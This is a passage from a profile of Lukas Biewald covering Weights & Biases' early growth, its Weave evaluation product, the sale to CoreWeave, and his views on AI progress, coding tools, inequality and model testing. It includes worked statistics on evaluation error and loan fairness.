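Their early tool mostly saved data from the command line. Van Pelt added a simple line chart of a run's progress, and customers kept asking about the chart. This surprised Lewis, who had assumed people who could program their own charts wouldn't need one. The founders then spent a week building an experiment tracker for a contact at Toyota Research Institute, who told them he wasn't very interested and wanted something else. Lewis said he didn't think anyone would pay for experiment tracking. Biewald privately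 suspected Lewis was right, but asked him to be more positive.

OpenAI wasn't keen at first either. When Van Pelt presented the product there, half the audience looked at their laptops. A week later OpenAI's robotics team called with a problem, and Van Pelt and Lewis worked through the night on the interface it wanted. The team soon added the software to its shared training code, and the volume of data took the website down. The two founders worked until five in the morning to fix it, but OpenAI hadn't noticed the outage.

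The robotics team's request is better evidence for Biewald's claim than his own complaints as an intern, because it came from busy researchers who wanted help. But OpenAI trained models on a scale that almost nobody else did, so its needs were weak evidence of how many other customers there would be. Toyota became one of the first paying customers, and for about a year the founders could interest hardly anyone else.

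In Unusual Ventures' *How Weights & Biases found product-market fit* (2023), Biewald said the product had been stuck at around 20 weekly users for about 18 months. Then Hamel Husain, an engineer at GitHub, called at Thanksgiving to say the product was so ugly he was going to use a competitor with worse features. The founders stopped adding features and spent a week cleaning up the design. Weekly users rose from 20 to 23, then to 26. One investor told Biewald to call back when he had thousands, but Biewald was encouraged that the same people kept returning.

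He credits the clean-up for the growth because little else about the product changed. But more companies were also beginning to use deep learning, and Lewis gives some of the credit to good timing. The company also let academics use the product for free and encouraged users to publish their results on its site. People searching for an obscure technical question would then find a Weights & Biases page that answered it.

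Investors put $5 million into Weights and Biases at its launch in 2018. *Machine learning startup Weights & Biases raises $15M* (2019) reported the next round, and Insight Partners led a $45 million round in February 2021. In August 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, both early users of the product, joined existing backers in investing another $50 million, according to Orrick's *AI and Machine Learning* (2023). By June 2023 more than half a million people at 700 companies were using the software, and investors had valued the business at over $1 billion. According to YesPress, it had more than a million users by 2024. These figures show that many people found the product useful, but not how many would pay for it.

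### Weave and the argument about evaluation

When Weights & Biases started, most of its users built their own models. By 2025 a company that wanted to translate documents could instead use a large language model, a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of text. Such a company had no training runs to record, so Biewald responded with Weave, a second product for people who build applications on models that someone else has trained.

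Weave records what happens each time the application runs, including every call to a model. Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the limit is 30. The assistant searched the shop's documents and then asked a model to write an answer. The record would show whether the search had found an out-of-date policy or the model had misread the current one. The engineer would fix the search in the first case, and probably the instructions to the model in the second.

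Weave also runs evaluations, fixed sets of tests that show whether a change has made an application better or worse. Biewald thinks people need to look at both individual examples and overall scores, but that many look at only one. Machine-learning researchers used to look only at overall scores, so his company tried to get them to examine individual examples. Many programmers who came to AI through language models instead try a few questions, decide that the answers look good and release the product, which people call testing by "vibes".

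He defended vibes as a good way to catch terrible mistakes. But he argued that they can't guide a team that is trying to get from 69% accuracy to 71% and then 73%, which is where he thinks every project ends up. The statistics support him, and they also show that a small evaluation won't do the job. If a model has true accuracy p and the team tests it on n randomly chosen examples, the standard error of its score is

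√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 150 examples and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. An improvement from 69% to 71% is just three more right answers, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 examples. Testing both versions on the same questions helps, because the team can then concentrate on the answers that changed.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are right, which is hard when two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence. Biewald said many customers have a second language model grade the answers. This is cheap, but the grader can be wrong too, so people still have to check some of its grades. Customers also keep separate sets of cases to test for mistakes the application must never make, such as insulting the company's own brand.

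### Free rivals and ready-made models

Weights & Biases always had to compete with free software. In the early days most people used TensorBoard, which came with TensorFlow. It ran on the user's own computer, so people shared their charts by emailing screenshots. It was also poor at comparing runs. MLflow was a bigger threat because the data company Databricks included it at no extra charge. Biewald said some engineers wanted to use Weights & Biases, but their bosses told them to use what they already had.

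In 2023 he replied that his company should do a few things well for the people who build models. He admitted that it would lose to every competitor on a checklist of features. He called executives' wish for one product that solves everything "a terrible idea". He had also decided against offering infrastructure, the computers that models run on, because it would be a distraction.

This was a good way to make something engineers liked, and their loyalty is probably why the company grew despite free competitors. It was less help to an engineer whose boss had already chosen MLflow. Two years later, Biewald said that complete solutions were "probably where the world is ultimately going".

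With ready-made models available, far fewer people might need experiment tracking. Biewald largely accepted that most applications would no longer need a custom model, but he argued that many more people would need Weave than had ever trained a model. He added that the original product was gaining users faster than ever because the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had revived interest in reinforcement learning. He gave no figures for either product. His argument for Weave is plausible, since an application can fail no matter who trained its model. But by his own account, many potential customers first have to be persuaded that evaluations are worth the trouble.

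### The sale to CoreWeave

The cloud company CoreWeave announced in March 2025 that it was buying Weights & Biases, and it completed the purchase on 5 May (CoreWeave, 2025). YesPress gives the price as $1.7 billion, but its profile wrongly includes Lewis among the founders who had worked at CrowdFlower.

Biewald said the company could have continued alone. He sold it to CoreWeave because he thought one or two firms would end up with most of the market, and he didn't want his to be stuck in a niche. As part of CoreWeave, it could offer executives the complete package they wanted and had more money to build products. A closer view of the hardware would also help it warn researchers when a faulty machine was disrupting their training.

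Customers had an obvious reason to worry that a tool owned by one cloud company might stop working well with the others. Biewald promised that Weights & Biases would continue to support every cloud, but CoreWeave still has a reason to steer Weights & Biases users towards its own machines. In Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*, chief executive Michael Intrator said that Weights & Biases customers had signed cloud contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the second half of the year. Some of those customers might have come to CoreWeave anyway, and the contracts would make up less than 1.5% of the $66.8 billion of contracted future revenue in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

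Biewald stayed on as chief executive of Weights & Biases after the sale. He said in 2025 that one of his challenges was keeping a company of more than 250 people moving quickly inside a much larger one. The combined teams launched a service for running models, along with tools for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. CoreWeave later extended both Weave and the original tracking product, now called Models, for people building agents and robots. The 2026 range also includes a research agent called ARIA and a product called Forge.

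## What Biewald says AI will do

ARIA is a modest commercial version of an idea Biewald has had since childhood. Experiment tracking recorded engineers' runs but left them to decide what to try next. ARIA uses those records to recommend improvements to the model. Riley (2026), in *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases*, reported ARIA's launch in June.

### Software that improves software

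As a boy writing programs, Biewald wondered whether computers could write them instead, and AI seemed to him like "humanity's last project". In 2025 he told Seth Levine, the host of Learning from Machine Learning, that if computers can program other computers, people can solve "literally every problem that humans face". He called this the most powerful technology anyone could build, because it would include every other project.

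The argument depends on programs improving themselves. A program that can improve algorithms can also improve its own, so each version helps build a better one. Once the programs are good enough, people can use them to work on medicine or energy instead of more software.

The best objection comes from Biewald's own career: software that rewrites itself still needs a way to tell whether the new version is better. His Othello program could improve without help because every game had a clear winner, but Yahoo's search engine depended on people to judge its results. AI can do some of that judging, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust its judgments.

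Some problems also take time that software can't remove. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and six of those years are trials in people. Even if software eliminated all the other work, the drug would still take six years. Better software might design a shorter trial or a drug that is more likely to pass, but doctors would still have to wait five years to learn whether a patient survives that long.

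These two points suggest that "every problem" is too strong, though they don't show that Biewald is wrong about how powerful such software would be. He was more restrained in his 2018 essay, where he wrote that machine learning had the potential to solve the world's biggest problems and noted that image recognition had gone from unsolvable to solved in a couple of years.

### Why he thinks AI is underhyped

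When Levine asked him about the gap between hype and reality, Biewald replied that AI was "so underhyped" that nobody could hype it enough. Some people were disappointed that it hadn't yet solved all their business problems, and he told them to relax, because it obviously would soon. "Wait a month," he added, apparently as a joke. He also admitted that, living in San Francisco, he doesn't really know how much hype there is elsewhere.

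Part of his enthusiasm came from using the tools. CoreWeave's engineers use Kubernetes, a system for running programs on large groups of machines, which Biewald had never learned. He asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to run his jobs there, and it started them after a couple of questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, put a small game online for him. He thought that applying language models to almost anything was probably a good business idea, and that robotics was about to become huge. Friends kept asking whether they were too late to start an AI company, and he told them they were early. He said he would give his younger self the same advice. Levine's *You think you're late, but you're early* takes its title from that advice.

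Biewald said that trying to make AI work between about 2003 and 2016 had slowly crushed his optimism, and he expected AlphaGo to lose. His later confidence is therefore more interesting than that of someone who had predicted a breakthrough every year. But his opinions have also suited his business interests. It was convenient to doubt new algorithms when he sold data labels, and to be excited about AI once he was an executive at CoreWeave, which rents out the computers AI runs on. The speaker profile *Lukas Biewald* now lists him as CoreWeave's senior vice president of AI initiatives and the former chief executive of Weights & Biases.

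"Soon" is also hard to check, because he gave no date and didn't say what would count as solving a business problem. He was less sure about why the technology works. He wondered how much of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, would reappear if history were rerun a thousand times. Researchers rarely publish findings that a different design did equally well, and chip makers now build their hardware around this one, so a design that won by accident could have become permanent. He also couldn't work out why some reward functions, the rules that score a program's behaviour in reinforcement learning, succeed where others fail, and said, "I'm more confused these days than I was in the past."

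### Who gains from AI coding tools

Levine then asked what would happen to software developers. Biewald said he had no special insight, but that the best developers seemed to be gaining the most from AI. He might have expected it to spread programming ability more widely, and he agreed that people who weren't developers could now make software, but that effect seemed weaker. "It sort of seems like everything we do kind of increases inequality," he said, calling this unfortunate.

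Biewald would once have guessed that automating code would lead him to hire more developers, since each would get more done. By 2025 he was no longer sure. He thought very small teams, or even one person, might do better, and that engineers with a good sense of what a product should do would have an advantage. He suggested learning to write code by hand if it's fun, the way woodworking is fun, and imagined "artisanal" software libraries with charming bugs.

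His evidence was the teams he had met at companies such as Cursor, which seemed to consist of a few extremely hard-working and effective people. This is weak support for a general claim, because these were some of the most successful AI start-ups in the world, and he would have been much less likely to hear of a failed company with an equally small team. He also already believed that some engineers are ten times as productive as others, and was surprised that anyone doubted it.

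*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the best-known study of the question, found the opposite pattern in a different job, customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents who answered questions by text chat for a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies based on each conversation, which the agents could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

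The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced and skilled got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. If a new agent resolves two problems an hour and a veteran resolves three, a 30% gain for the new agent alone would shrink the gap from 1 problem an hour to 0.4. The economists' explanation was that the assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents already knew to do, and passed it on to everybody else.

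A large January 2026 study of programmers is closer to Biewald's view. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, and that this had raised developers' output by 3.6%. Early-career developers used AI more than experienced ones did, but only experienced developers' output rose significantly.

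The difference may arise because many customers ask a support agent the same question. A good answer from last month will often work again, and the agent soon learns whether it did. A programmer has to decide what to build and then judge whether the code is right, which may not become clear for months. For example, an AI tool might write a payment function that passes every test but charges a customer twice if she clicks the button twice. An experienced developer is more likely to have seen that mistake and to check for it.

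But the evidence on programmers is mixed. Kevin Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues ran experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, giving a randomly chosen group an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and the less experienced ones gained more. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub study, which relied on inferences about who was using AI and counted contributions without measuring their value. Beginners at a big company may also have senior colleagues to catch their mistakes before they do harm, which someone working alone on a public project may lack.

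Both studies mostly cover tools that suggested a few lines of code at a time, while Biewald was talking about AI agents that can take on a whole task. These agents could favour experts more, since they leave people with the planning and checking, or they could favour beginners if they become good enough to do the checking too. Both studies also compare developers by experience, while he was talking about talent. His claim is a reasonable guess about programming in 2025, but the results for support agents show that it is wrong as a general rule.

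Inequality also depends on who has a job. If AI made every programmer twice as productive, the percentage gaps between them would stay the same. But if companies responded by hiring half as many programmers and no longer hiring beginners, inequality would still rise. Biewald's doubts about hiring more developers are therefore as relevant to inequality as his remark about the best developers.

### Safety and better tools

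Biewald's clearest written statement on the dangers of AI is a short passage in the 2018 essay. He wrote that machine learning, like every powerful technology, "will create lots of problems to wrestle with". He said that every practitioner he knew wanted their models to be safe, fair and reliable, and that this was really hard to achieve. He immediately turned to tools, arguing that people can't build great models with bad ones any more than they can paint well with a bad brush.

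He explained the connection more fully to Practical AI in 2020. When ordinary programmers release bad code, they are supposed to improve the system that let it through. Biewald had learned this at Yahoo, where code he submitted crashed the search engine. A colleague called him a moron, but he thought the company should have put more controls on his work. He said people who build models had few such controls, and that this was becoming dangerous as their work spread to places where a mistake could hurt someone.

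Controls from ordinary software don't transfer easily to AI models. Programmers often run automated tests on every change and block the release if any test fails. A model that is right 99% of the time will fail about ten of 1,000 independent tests, and its chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 23,000. The usual rule would block almost every release, including big improvements. According to the speaker profile, Biewald prefers layers of tests: checks for unacceptable failures that every version must pass, quick tests for daily work, and larger evaluations that run less often.

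He also wanted to build tools that monitor a model after its release, because conditions can change after the model is trained. A weeding machine might encounter a weed that was rare when the team took its training photographs. In 2020 he said the lack of such monitoring made him nervous, and that it should worry anyone.

Biewald thought better tools would make many failures easier to find, such as a self-driving model's poor accuracy on pedestrians. He said his product would show customers whether their model was 95% or 99% accurate, but not whether that was good enough. He thought errors were inevitable even in life-or-death uses, and that people make them too. He believed companies should plan for errors instead of claiming there are none.

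This leaves open who decides how many errors of each kind are acceptable. Fairness is one example. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans in two towns, with 100 applicants in each. In the first town 80 would repay, and in the second 40 would. In both towns the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. That looks fair, since equally reliable applicants have the same chance wherever they live.

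In the first town, though, the bank approves 68 people and 4 of them default, which is about 6%. In the second, it approves 44 people and 12 default, about 27%. If the bank tightens its standard in the second town to bring the default rates closer together, it will turn away more people there who would have repaid. A good evaluation can include all of these numbers, but the bank, its customers and its regulator may reasonably disagree about which ones should be equal. Similarly, CrowdFlower could measure its workers' accuracy closely, but that didn't settle what it owed them.

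Biewald told Practical AI that practitioners were good people who cared more about AI safety than society gave them credit for. He was in a position to know many of them, but the ones he knew best were customers who had chosen a tool for inspecting their models. Even if he is right, the engineer who notices that a model misses pedestrians may not be the one who decides when the car goes on sale. He also said that engineers sometimes couldn't even choose their own tracking software.

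### Gradient Dissent

Biewald has hosted the podcast Gradient Dissent since at least 2020. The name is a pun on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. He told Practical AI that he was already having long conversations with customers to work out what to build, and that recording them gave him an excuse to ask broader questions. Levine noted that Biewald also asks guests what they would work on if they had unlimited time. Biewald said he asks because he wonders what he would do if he weren't running a company.

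Many guests on *Gradient Dissent*, the Weights & Biases podcast, build models or sell products to people who do. Guests have included Koller, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and engineers working on self-driving cars and farm machines. The linguist Emily Bender talked about the problems with ever-larger language models, and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, talked about AI policy. More recent episodes feature the heads of GitHub and Atlassian on AI and programming jobs, and a US Navy captain on the ethics of lethal AI systems. The podcast was still running in February 2026, when Biewald interviewed Carina Hong, whose company Axiom uses AI to check mathematical proofs.

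Biewald does not appear to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction, how governments should regulate it, or whether companies should slow its development.
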